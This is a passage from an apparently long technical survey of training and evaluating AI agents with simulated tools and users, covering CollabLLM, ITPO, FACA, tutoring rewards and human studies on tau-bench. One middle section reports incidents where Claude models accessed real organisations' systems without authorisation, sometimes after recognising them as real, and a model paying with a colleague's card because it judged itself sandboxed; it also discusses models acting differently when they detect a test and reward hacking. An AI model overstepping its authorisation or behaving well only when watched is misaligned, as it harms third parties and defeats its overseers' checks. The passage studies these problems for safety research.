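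The more varied data also made the simulator overestimate success, which the ratio does not capture. Across the four agents that had contributed to neither data set, average success inside the simulator rose from 25.9% to 43.5%, while average success on replay hardly changed, from 33.3% to 33.7%. The first simulator therefore underestimated success by about seven points, and the second overestimated it by about ten. The second simulator is arguably no better for a trainer who uses simulated success as the reward.

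Simulated outcomes can be useful despite such errors. In another WebShop experiment, agents used the simulator to predict the outcome of each purchase, and completed it only if the prediction was success. All seven agents did better in the real shop with these checks. GPT-4o, for example, rose from 29.4% to 36.7% with up to 50 checks. More checks didn't always help. GPT-4-turbo rose from 17.7% to 33.3% with up to two checks, but reached only 25.6% with up to 50.

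### Permissive simulators

A simulator is too permissive if it returns success for a call that the real tool would reject. Ren and colleagues put faulty calls in GTM's training data, which helps to prevent this. The calls contain four kinds of mistake: arguments of the wrong type, missing arguments, arguments that the tool does not have, and values that make no sense. A simulator can detect most of these from the tool's specification, but it needs the history to detect an invalid second refund for the same ticket, because the call itself is well formed.

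Simulated error messages can be unrealistic too. *MCP-Persona* (2026), a benchmark of personal applications, compared simulated tools with real ones in the same state, so that missing user records could not explain any differences. A baseline simulator returned generic error messages, while the benchmark's own code-based tools reproduced the real server's specific error codes and formats. Replies from the benchmark's tools scored about three times as high as the baseline's on two measures of similarity to the real replies. In Simia-RL's office tasks, by contrast, the simulator's error messages were more informative than the real software's.

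*Gecko* offers some evidence that simulated tools do not make rewards too generous. A language model judged whether runs had succeeded, once with real tool results and once with simulated ones. In both conditions it recognised 87.5% of failed runs and passed the other eighth as successes, so those errors came from the judge rather than the simulation. It recognised 96.7% of successful runs with real results and 91.3% with simulated ones, so simulating the tools made it slightly too harsh on successful runs.

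*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites a false positive rate of 31.2% for safety tests with emulated tools, a figure from the original work on ToolEmu. A false positive here is an apparent failure by the agent that would not be a failure in reality. The survey also finds that rates of unsafe behaviour are higher on more realistic benchmarks than on less realistic ones that test similar risks. Models may behave differently when they recognise an artificial setting, but the tasks also differ, so realism may not be the cause.

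### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested rather than in real use. It can undermine training in a simulator even if every simulated result is correct. If a model can tell that the airline it serves does not exist, its rewards shape how it treats imaginary airlines, and it may treat a real one differently. It might follow the rules only when it recognises a test. It might also learn that drastic actions do no harm in simulations, then take one on a real system that it mistakes for a simulation.

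OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental run. Such rates are hard to interpret when they rely on what a model writes in its reasoning. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, cautions in a September 2026 analysis that models do not always write out all of their reasoning. A low rate may therefore mean that a model did not recognise the test, or only that it did not mention it.

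### Real systems mistaken for simulated ones

Conversely, a model can mistake reality for a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes how three Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The models were taking security tests that an outside company had built with fictional targets. They were told in their prompts that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

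The disclosure describes what each model thought its environment was, based largely on the model's written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the system was real in all four of its runs. In two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. It did not stop in any of the four runs.

Claude Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then concluded that the internet it had reached was simulated. It did not recognise the issuers of the websites' security certificates, which were genuine, and it took the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was staged. The true date can easily look wrong to a model whose training data ends earlier.

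The third model, an internal research model, treated real machines as part of the exercise for most of its run. Late in the run, it concluded that its target was real, and it stopped.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, since the models had "arguably reasonably" believed that the real systems were simulated. By September, Anthropic had changed its mind. It now says it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they said they believed.

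Part of the reason was an experiment with Mythos 5. Researchers showed the tool results from the incident to separate copies of the model, one at a time and without context. The copies judged 79% of the results to be likely signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly labelled the evidence as real after 1% of its actions and described it as part of the simulation after 72%. The model could evidently recognise signs of a real system, but it seldom did so during the task.

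Recognising these signs might not have stopped Mythos 5 from acting outside the test environment. The researchers also restarted the model from points in the transcript with altered evidence. With clearer signs of a real system at one decision point, it wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%. It still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of runs, much as before. An explicit statement that the machine was on the public internet stopped it from taking its planned route, but in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

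Telling Opus 4.7 that it lacked permission changed its behaviour more than giving it evidence that the company was real. When researchers questioned it at points during the incident, it said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had authorisation. Adding evidence that the company was real hardly changed how often it acted against the system (69% of runs before, 67% after). A notice in the system's output that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and an explicit prohibition in the user's message reduced it to zero.

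Anthropic has since found a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. This model never described its surroundings as simulated, though it usually treated its targets as part of the exercise. So only two of the four models mistook the real internet for a simulation. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the model's internet access was deliberate, so misconfiguration was not the cause.

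### Whether simulated training teaches the habit

Anthropic suggests that training may have contributed, because many of its training environments are simulations, which may bias models towards assuming they are in one when unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes, the model reasoned that it was in a simulation while treating reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour as acceptable. These episodes were concentrated in computer-use tasks, some of which had faults that blocked the intended solution. In one case, the model paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card on the grounds that it was in a sandbox. It was in a sandbox, so an evaluator would have found no factual error in its reasoning.

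It is less clear that the model learned to reason this way from rewards. In the relevant groups of tasks, the rate fell from 0.65% early in Mythos 5's training to 0.14% late in it, whereas a habit that earned extra reward should have become more common. Anthropic looked for a single root cause and did not find one. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate the incidents.

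Training in artificial tasks can also teach restraint. Anthropic trained a version of Mythos 5 on more tasks designed to teach appropriate boundaries. In some tasks of this kind, a legitimate obstacle makes success impossible, and the model earns a reward only by accepting failure. Tests that were also simulated scored models from 1 to 10 on how severely they twisted the evidence or the rules to suit their plans, with higher scores being worse. This version averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

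The same difficulty affects Anthropic's attempt to recreate the Mythos 5 incident safely. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of simulated runs, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. In every run with such an action, the model had described at least part of the situation as fake, and this time it was right. The results therefore don't show how often the newer models would do the same to a system they believed was real.

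Anthropic points out that a language model wrote the human messages in this test, and that their style may have revealed the simulation. An emulated environment could have the same problem, since a language model writes all its tool results. A simulator could get every fact right and still be recognisable from its writing style, which a comparison of success rates would not detect.

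## Rewards computed from conversations with simulated users

A simulated tool only has to return a result, but a simulated user also affects where the conversation goes next. To reward a clarifying question fairly, for example, a trainer has to give it some credit for the better document it leads to later, a problem researchers call credit assignment.

CollabLLM, the method that Wu and colleagues developed at Stanford, Microsoft and Georgia Tech, solves it by simulating what would follow each response.

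### How CollabLLM scores a response

1. The trainer takes a conversation that ends with a user's message, and a candidate response to that message.
2. GPT-4o-mini plays the user. Its prompt contains a goal that the policy cannot see, such as a finished article that the user would be happy with. The prompt also contains instructions to be vague at first, make little effort, slip up occasionally and end the chat once satisfied.
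3. The simulated user and the policy continue the conversation for up to *w* turns, where a turn is one user message and one response. Wu and colleagues mostly use *w* = 2.
4. The trainer returns to the candidate response and repeats step 3 until there are three continuations.
5. Each continuation gets a score, and the mean of the scores is the candidate's multiturn-aware reward.

If *h* is the conversation so far, *m* the response, *f* the turns that follow and *g* the hidden goal, then

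```
MR(m | h, g) = E[ R*(h, m, f | g) ],   with f drawn from P(f | h, m)

R*     ≈  R_ext + R_int
R_ext  =  S( final product, reference )
R_int  =  − min( λ × number of tokens, 1 ) + judge's score
```

The extrinsic part, *R*_ext, compares the final product with a reference. When the product is code, for example, *S* depends on whether the program passes its tests. The intrinsic part, *R*_int, covers the user's experience. It subtracts a penalty for length, counted in tokens (word fragments), and adds a language model's score from 0 to 1 for qualities such as engagement.

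The penalty cannot exceed 1. For code and mathematics, λ is 0.0005, so the penalty reaches its maximum at 2,000 tokens and further tokens do not increase it. The starting model wrote an average of 3,400 tokens per mathematics conversation. If the count covers the whole conversation, as the formula implies, many of these conversations already exceeded 2,000 tokens.

Wu and colleagues use the reward to rank candidates for DPO, or feed it directly to PPO. To build training conversations, they keep the best candidate, add the first simulated turn that followed it, and repeat the process from there.

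Three continuations give only a rough estimate. Suppose one response leads to success 60% of the time and another 40%, and each is scored only by how many of its three continuations succeed. The better response scores higher 54% of the time, ties 28% of the time, and scores lower 18% of the time. Training can still work because such errors partly cancel over thousands of comparisons.

### When a question beats an answer

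Suppose a user asks for a farewell speech and secretly wants a short, funny one. One candidate response is a formal speech of 600 tokens. The other is a 40-token question about the tone and length. With invented scores and λ = 0.0001, the rewards might be:

| Response | Window | Match with goal | Token penalty | Judge | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speech | *w* = 0 | 0.30 | −0.06 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
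| Question | *w* = 0 | 0.00 | −0.004 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Immediate speech | *w* = 2, mean of three | 0.35 | −0.20 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Question | *w* = 2, mean of three | 0.50 | −0.10 | 0.70 | 1.10 |

At *w* = 0, the question scores lower than the formal speech because there is no speech to compare with the goal. At *w* = 2, the user who received the formal speech complains twice, and the rewrites improve the speech only a little. The user who received the question answers it, and the policy writes a better speech in half as many tokens. The three continuations after the question score 1.20, 1.15 and 0.95. The last score is lower because the user's answer was vague.

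This result depends on the simulated user's willingness to answer. If half of real users gave up when questioned and got nothing from the conversation, the question would be worth 0.55 on average, no more than the immediate speech, but a simulator that always answers would not show this.

In a real example from Wu and colleagues, a user wanted code to split a text file into words. The immediate answer removed common words without asking, which the user did not want. A judge of immediate helpfulness rated this answer above a clarifying question. The full formula gave the question a slightly higher score even at *w* = 0, and a much higher one at *w* = 2 and *w* = 3.

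### CollabLLM's results with simulated and real users

Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on three tasks. In the first, the assistant helps a user write a document, and BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences, compares the result with a real article. The other two are coding and difficult mathematics. GPT-4o-mini also played the user in the tests:

| Assistant | Documents (BLEU) | Code (% passing) | Mathematics (% correct) | Interactivity, in the same order |
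|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.2 | 9.3 | 11.0 | 46, 22, 44 |
| The same model, prompted to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0 | 12.5 | 62, 34, 46 |
| CollabLLM, trained with online DPO | 36.8 | 13.0 | 16.5 | 92, 52, 60 |

The headline results are average relative gains over the prompted model of 18.5% in task performance and 46.3% in interactivity. In absolute terms, task performance rose by 1.8 to 4 points. The 4-point gain was in mathematics and amounts to eight of the 200 problems.

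Programs calculated the BLEU scores and ran the code, but language models judged the mathematics answers and the interactivity. The prompt for the interactivity judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reserved the top mark for assistants that ask all the relevant questions. The training reward also included an engagement score given by a language model. The 46.3% figure therefore mainly confirms that the training produced the behaviour it rewarded.

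On the document task, Wu and colleagues also trained models with three immediate rewards: a judge's helpfulness score, the extrinsic score alone, and the full formula at *w* = 0. Models trained with *w* = 1, 2 or 3 did better than these on BLEU, length and interactivity. Wider windows generally improved results, and they chose *w* = 2 to balance performance against computation.

A CollabLLM model trained only on coding also asked for clarification more often on a reading test that mixes ambiguous and clear questions. It did so on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the original Llama. But it also answered fewer of the clear questions directly (72%, down from 90%), so some of the added requests for clarification were unnecessary.

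The most important test involved 201 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with one of the three assistants, over at least eight exchanges. CollabLLM's users spent 10.4% less time than users of the original Llama and 15.6% less than users of the prompted version, which often asked unnecessary questions.

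Wu and colleagues also report that satisfaction rose by 17.6%. This appears to be the difference between the shares of users who rated their document 9 or 10 out of 10 with CollabLLM (56.9%) and with the original Llama (39.3%). The published percentages fit groups of 58 and 61 people. With groups that small, the margin of error on the difference is about 18 percentage points, so the true difference could be close to zero.

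No participant in this study used a model trained on immediate rewards. CollabLLM also learned from conversations in which GPT-4o, a stronger model, had written the assistant's responses. Some of the benefit for real users may therefore have come from training on good conversations about writing, rather than from using a reward that accounts for later turns.

### One score for the whole conversation

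An approach that takes less compute is to let each conversation run to its end and give every response in it the same score. *MIMESIS* (2026) does this with GRPO and a trained simulator that stays fixed while the policy learns. It also turns the simulated user's thoughts and reactions into coaching notes on individual responses, because the shared score does not show which response helped.

Giving every response in a conversation the same score rewards a mistake as much as the later response that repaired it. The policy can still learn, since useful responses appear more often in successful conversations, but it needs many conversations to distinguish them from the rest. CollabLLM's candidate responses share the same history, so any difference in what follows comes from the response or from chance.

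### Dividing the score between turns

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, learn from finished conversations how much each turn contributed. (They are a different team from the one behind MTR.) Their method, ITPO, trains a second language model alongside the policy, starting from the same parameters. It compares the probability that this model gives each token of a response with the probability that a fixed reference model gives it:

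```
score of turn k:       s_k = sum over its tokens of  β × log( p_second / p_reference )
fit to the outcome:    σ( s_1 + ... + s_K )  ≈  R
reward for turn k:     R_k = R × exp(s_k / η) / ( exp(s_1 / η) + ... + exp(s_K / η) )
```

Training adjusts the second model until the sum of the turn scores predicts the outcome *R*, a number from 0 to 1. The last line is for a variant called Norm-ITPO, which divides *R* among the turns. Wang and colleagues set η to 0.4. If a successful conversation has turn scores of 1.0, 0.2 and 0.2, the first turn gets 0.79 of the reward and the other two get about 0.11 each.

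No person has to label the turns. But the second model learns which turns tend to occur in successful conversations, and this is weaker evidence of a turn's effect than a comparison of two responses to the same message. If policies often greet users warmly in easy conversations, the model may score warm greetings highly just because those tasks were easy.

Wang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter policy on mathematics, documents and medical consultations, with a 14-billion-parameter model as the user. In the mathematics task, the user initially holds back part of the problem. With GRPO, the results were:

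| How responses get credit | Mathematics (% correct) | Documents (BLEU) | Medical diagnosis score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.8 | 25.0 | 25.5 |
| Same score for every turn | 26.4 | 39.3 | 66.4 |
| Random division between turns | 26.6 | 38.5 | 62.0 |
| Division by a model judge | 30.6 | 42.5 | 63.1 |
| Learned scores for single tokens | 30.2 | 39.5 | 56.4 |
| ITPO | 26.4 | 44.6 | 67.6 |
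| Norm-ITPO | 31.1 | 42.8 | 71.7 |

Norm-ITPO beat the shared score on all three tasks, but it beat the model judge only slightly on mathematics and documents. Model judges also graded the mathematics and medical answers, and none of the tests involved real users.

To check whether the learned scores made sense, three experts picked the best and worst turns in 32 conversations. Norm-ITPO matched 48 of these 64 choices, compared with about 16 expected from guessing. Gemini 3.0 Pro, a much larger model used as a judge, matched 58. The training experiment used a 14-billion-parameter judge because a commercial model would have been too slow and expensive. A better judge might have narrowed the gap in that experiment.

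### Using the simulated user's reaction

In *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026) assign credit based on the simulated user's next message. The simulator writes each message with a private label describing what the user is doing. The score is +1 if the user confirms a proposal, closes the conversation or supplies requested information, −1 if the user asks for clarification, challenges a solution or changes the goal, and 0 if the message is vague.

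The FACA method compares these numbers across rollouts at the same point in the conversation. It then adds at most half of the result to the usual GRPO comparison of final outcomes, which is based on the actual state of a database.

Averaged over nine customer-service domains and three training runs, this raised success from 34.7% to 40.6% for an 8-billion-parameter policy and from 42.5% to 52.7% for a 14-billion-parameter one. Nearly all of the larger policy's improvement came from two telecom domains. Its success rate rose from 26.3% to 83.6% in one of them but fell from 69.0% to 62.3% in one retail domain. The smaller policy's telecom gain disappeared when Zhao and colleagues randomly swapped positive and negative reactions, so the content of the reactions mattered.

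However, users' reactions can be misleading. When an agent correctly refuses a refund, the user may challenge the refusal, and FACA counts the challenge against the agent. Zhao and colleagues limit the weight of reactions partly for this reason, and say the limit reduces the risk of reward hacking but does not remove it.

Other systems compute rewards from the simulated user's inner state. In *EIBench* (2026), a benchmark and training method for handling emotions, the simulator updates the user's emotion and relationship with the assistant after every reply, and these changes become the rewards. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) trains simulators to evaluate each response from the user's point of view. This removes the need for a separate judge, but it has the same drawback as o4-mini's double role in Simia-RL.

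### Simulated students

The reward can also depend on what the simulated user manages to do afterwards, such as whether a tutored student succeeds. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter tutor to help a simulated student with mathematics problems. Llama-3.1-8B played the student, and the problems were ones it usually gets wrong on its own.

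The tutor and student talk for up to 16 turns, and then the student answers the problem several times. Let *r*_sol be the share of correct answers. Model judges also check whether the tutor gave away the solution and whether it was helpful. If they all accept the dialogue, *r*_ped is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The reward is

```
r = r_sol + (r_ped − 1) × λ
```

With λ = 0.75, a tutor receives a reward of 0.25 if it reveals the solution and the student then answers correctly every time. It receives the same reward for an acceptable dialogue if the student answers correctly a quarter of the time.

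Without this penalty, the tutor gave away the solution in 89.5% of its conversations:

| Tutor | Rise in student's success (percentage points) | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

At λ = 0, the student gave correct answers, but often because the tutor had told it what to write. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that a proper test of learning would come later and use different problems. Their student could not pass such a test the way a person does, because its parameters never change and anything it has learned exists only in the transcript. They also did not test the tutor with real students.

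*PEARL* (2026) also trains tutors with simulated students, but it has a judge rate the finished dialogue on several measures. The judge can directly penalise a tutor for giving away the answer, but its score depends on how the teaching looks to the judge.

*StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) bases its simulated students on records of real ones. For chess, it trained a small model on 100,000 records from 100 players, then adapted copies of it to 30 other players. These copies predicted a player's next move 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 given the player's history. After guidance from a tutor, the copies switched from a bad move to the recommended one 91% of the time, compared with 72% for GPT-5.4.

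The second comparison provides little evidence about how real players learn. The players made the bad moves, but a language model wrote the guidance and a chess engine supplied the corrected moves. The simulator therefore learned to follow good advice, with no evidence of how often the players would have followed it.

To train a tutor, Yang and colleagues show it a real player's mistake and pass its advice to the simulator, this time the version trained on all the players together. The reward depends on how much the chess engine prefers the simulator's new move to the original one. Competitive players then rated advice from three tutors without knowing which was which:

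| Tutor | Free of misleading errors | Teaching (1–5) | Fit to the student (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| Rewarded with GPT-5.4 as the student | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| Rewarded with StudentSim | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

Yang and colleagues attribute the improvement to their student simulator, but the StudentSim reward also penalised advice that misdescribed the board and rewarded the intended teaching style, which the GPT-5.4 reward did not. These two parts of the reward correspond closely to the first and third columns, where the gains were largest. The study also relied on 74 sets of ratings by eight people, who judged the advice itself, not whether it improved anyone's chess.

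### What the methods cost

CollabLLM needs the most computation. With *w* = 2 and three continuations, scoring one response takes six user messages, six further responses and three judgements. Eight conversations of five turns contain 80 messages, half of them from the policy. Continuing from all 40 responses adds up to 480 messages, for a total of up to 560, seven times as many as when only the finished conversations are scored. Wang and colleagues cite a similar increase, 8 to 10 times as many samples, for rewards based on sampled continuations in general.

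ITPO generates no extra conversations, but it has to train and store a second model as large as the policy. In Wang and colleagues' main experiments, training used two H100 GPUs, and the simulated users and judges ran on two more. FACA adds almost no computation because the simulator produces its private label together with the user's message. The student methods need at least one extra answer after each dialogue. Yang and colleagues' student is small enough to run locally, but using GPT-5.4 as the student means paying for a call in every rollout.

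Human users would cost far more than simulated ones. Wu and colleagues paid their participants $10 for a conversation of at least eight turns, or up to $1.25 per turn. Their training data for the document task contains 2,303 turns. Comparing just two candidate responses at each turn, with three two-turn continuations per response, would take 13,818 continuations. At that rate, they would cost up to about $35,000.

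## How simulated users differ from people

Simulated conversations are easy to produce, but a reward based on them is only as good as the simulated user. A simulated user can write the user's messages, which determine what the policy has to respond to, and can also judge the result, for instance by rating the conversation at the end. CollabLLM uses separate models for these two tasks, while some other systems use one model for both.

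To measure how well language models do each job, researchers have had people and language models play the same user with the same assistant.

### Tau-bench with people as the customers

Tau-bench, which Yao, Shinn and colleagues introduced in *τ-bench* (2024), tests agents on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. Each task has written instructions for the customer, a set of company rules and an executable database. In one retail task, the customer wants to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat, but only the thermostat if the shop has no suitable keyboard. A language model normally plays this customer. At the end, a program gives a reward of 1 if the database matches the one correct result and the agent's replies contain the required information, and 0 otherwise. (The newer tau2-bench adds a telecom company whose customers can use tools too, as *MUA-RL* (2025) describes.)

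Zhou, Sun and colleagues (*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, 2026) kept the tasks but replaced the simulated customer with 451 paid participants from the United States. GPT-5.2 was the only agent. Three people attempted each of the 165 tasks, then answered a survey about the outcome and the service. The researchers also ran the tasks with 31 language models as the customer, four of them fine-tuned to act as users or to sound human.

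### How the User-Sim Index is calculated

Four of the study's measures cover behaviour. Programs calculate them from word lists and text patterns:

- **Communication style (D1)** covers features such as message length, politeness and the use of dashes.
- **Information pattern (D2)** covers how much the customer discloses and how early, such as the number of order numbers and email addresses per turn.
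- **Clarification (D3)** covers expressions of doubt or certainty, questions and pushback.
- **Error reaction (D4)** covers emotional language, accusations and changes of plan.

For each feature, the Sørensen–Dice coefficient compares the simulator's average, *M*, with the average for people, *H*:

```
Dice = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)
```

For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's turns contained a polite expression, compared with 15.3% of people's turns. The score is

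```
100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3) = 3060 / 64.3 ≈ 47.6
```

Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's turns had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's, which gives GPT-4o a score of 6.7 on this feature. Its D1, the average of its scores on all eight style features, is 31.5.

The Dice score depends on ratios, so rare behaviours count as much as common ones. In one set of 50 tasks, people asked what the agent meant in 0.8% of their turns. A simulator that never asks scores 0 on this feature, although its conversations may look almost the same as people's.

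The calibration measure is an adapted form of expected calibration error (ECE). It shows whether the agent succeeds about as often with the simulator as with people on tasks of similar difficulty. Zhou and colleagues sort the tasks into five levels according to the agent's average success with all the simulators, then calculate

```
ECE = sum over levels of  (share of tasks) × | success with simulator − success with people |
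```

The last component, Eval, covers the judging job. A language model answers the survey about the same conversations that people rated. With all answers on a scale from 0 to 1, Eval is 100 × (1 − mean absolute error). The User-Sim Index (USI) is the average of the six components:

```
USI = ( D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval ) / 6
```

Comparing groups of participants with each other gives a score of 92.7, the level a perfect simulator might be expected to reach. The best of the 31 simulators scored 76.0:

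| Customer | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 | Eval | ECE | USI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, compared with other people | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 0.081 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 0.119 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.6 | 88.9 | 68.2 | 76.9 | 73.7 | 0.111 | 74.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 72.1 | 0.172 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 0.096 | 71.2 |
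| UserLM-8B (fine-tuned) | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 67.4 | 0.140 | 62.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 72.7 | 0.081 | 60.3 |

Communication style accounts for about 7 points of the 16.7-point gap between DeepSeek-V3.1 and people, ratings for about 4, and calibration for less than 1. The index therefore depends heavily on how a simulator writes, which may matter less to a trainer than whether the agent succeeds on the right tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched the human figure for calibration but had one of the lowest overall scores.

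The human score for ratings also looks suspiciously high. It implies that ratings from people who had separate conversations differed by an average of 2.6% of the scale, but one step on most of the survey's questions is 25% to 50% of the scale. If the score compares averages rather than individual answers, the index overstates how far the simulators fall short as judges.

### Cooperative customers and easier tasks

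The simulated customers were more polite than people and varied less in how they wrote. In one task, when the agent asked for a name and postcode, a participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the customer, gave the same details in a full sentence and volunteered that it did not remember the order number. GPT-4o finished the task in three turns, while the participant needed eight.

Some simulators disclosed more at once than people did. UserLM-8B, a fine-tuned simulator, gave 4.8 identifiers per turn, compared with 2.6 for people, and expressed certainty in 10.6% of its turns, compared with 1.0%. GPT-4o instead expressed doubt in 14.6% of its turns, twice as often as people.

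When something went wrong, people were more likely to complain, while simulators were more likely to suggest another approach. In one airline task, the agent struggled to find the right booking. The human participant wrote "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o, as the simulated user, apologised, asked for help finding the booking and told the agent to go ahead and add bags to a different one. Such examples are only illustrations, and D4 counts emotional words and changes of plan in all turns, not only those after the agent makes a mistake.

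Agents had higher success rates with most general-purpose simulators than with people, which Zhou and colleagues call an "easy mode" for agents. GPT-5.2, for example, completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Success rates were lower with the four fine-tuned simulators than with people, but the researchers attribute this to the simulators' difficulty following complex instructions rather than to realism.

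Stronger models were not reliably better at simulating customers. In OpenAI's GPT series, the index tended to rise with a model's general ability, from 62.1 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1, but other families did not show this pattern. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 and the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, while Claude 3 Haiku scored 61.8 and the larger Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2. None of the 31 models is among today's strongest, so this could change, but trainers can't assume that a stronger model will make a more realistic simulator.

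A simulator can also have realistic habits and still give useless feedback. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, a different team, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), deliberately spoiled simulated users, for example by telling them to approve work with errors or missing parts. The behavioural index from the tau-bench study barely separated these users from normal ones, scoring 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. It scored 0.61 for users who stated all their requirements at the start, which D2 should pick up. The tasks involved building things like web apps and games, so the index may work better in customer service. The team was also proposing rival measures, though its own comparison of whole populations missed users who stopped too early.

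### Simulated customers as judges

Language models also rated the agent more favorably than people did. GPT-5.1's ratings were 1.11 points higher for the agent's human-likeness, on a three-option question, and 0.83 points higher for willingness to use the agent again, on a five-option question. Its ratings of task success were slightly lower than people's, by 0.15 points.

Ratings that are too generous by the same amount for every conversation would do little harm in training, but rating the worse of two conversations higher would do real harm. Mean absolute error does not distinguish between these errors, so a low Eval score can't show how much a simulator's ratings would harm training.

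Using tau-bench's own reward instead of the ratings does not solve the problem, because people often disagree with the reward. They considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that received a reward of 0, and judged 33% of those with a reward of 1 to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Faulty tasks and rewards may explain some of this disagreement, since auditors have found both in this version of the benchmark. But customers can also be wrong, because they may leave satisfied without knowing what the agent actually did, like the shopper who was promised an 8K television.

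### Hard tasks and different dialects

The evidence of inflated success is more mixed on a smaller set of tau-bench tasks. For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. They divided the American participants by age and by dialect, comparing White speakers of Standard American English with Black speakers of African American English. Most groups had about 40 people, who each completed four tasks.

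The choice of simulator alone changed the results. On all 115 retail tasks, the same agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer could mistake this nine-point difference for an improvement in the agent.

Seshadri and colleagues chose the 18 tasks by running every retail task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then picking three tasks at each possible number of successes, from zero to five. Average success with simulated customers was therefore 50% by design. With American participants it was 45.2%, and the calibration error was 15.1 percentage points. Simulation underestimated the agent on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderate ones. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of American participants on tasks it had always failed in simulation, but with only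 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time.

Part of the error on the hardest tasks probably comes from how the researchers selected them. An agent that completes a task a fifth of the time still has a 33% chance of failing it five times in a row. If all success rates were equally likely beforehand, an agent that had failed a task five times would succeed in about 14% of further simulated runs, on average. This could explain nearly half of the error on the hardest tasks, but very little of the error on the moderate ones.

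The agent also served some groups worse than others:

| Participants | Agent's success | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| African American English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| African American English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
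| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

Among people aged 18 to 34, the simulator matched speakers of African American English and Indian participants least well. The difference in success rates between speakers of the two American dialects remained significant after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, though the second figure comes from only 22 people. Differences in success rates between countries were not significant.

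The calibration errors are less certain. A group of 40 people provides about 27 conversations per difficulty level, so even a perfect simulator would show an error of seven or eight points from random variation. The errors in the table are larger than that, but small differences between countries mean little.

### How far the two tau-bench studies agree

Both studies found higher average success with simulated customers than with people. Zhou and colleagues found an advantage of up to 14 points. Seshadri and colleagues found an advantage of about five points over American participants, though speakers of Standard American English did as well as the simulator. GPT-4o's calibration error was 15.1 points in Seshadri and colleagues' smaller study and 9.6 in Zhou and colleagues' larger one, where it was close to the 8.1 points between groups of people.

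Differences in the studies' designs could explain much of this. The larger study used more tasks, a stronger agent and 31 simulators, and it based task difficulty on the average across all 31. The smaller study based difficulty on five runs with one simulator. It also removed names and personality cues from the instructions, so simulators had less to act out. Neither result supports a fixed correction, such as subtracting ten points from every simulated success rate.

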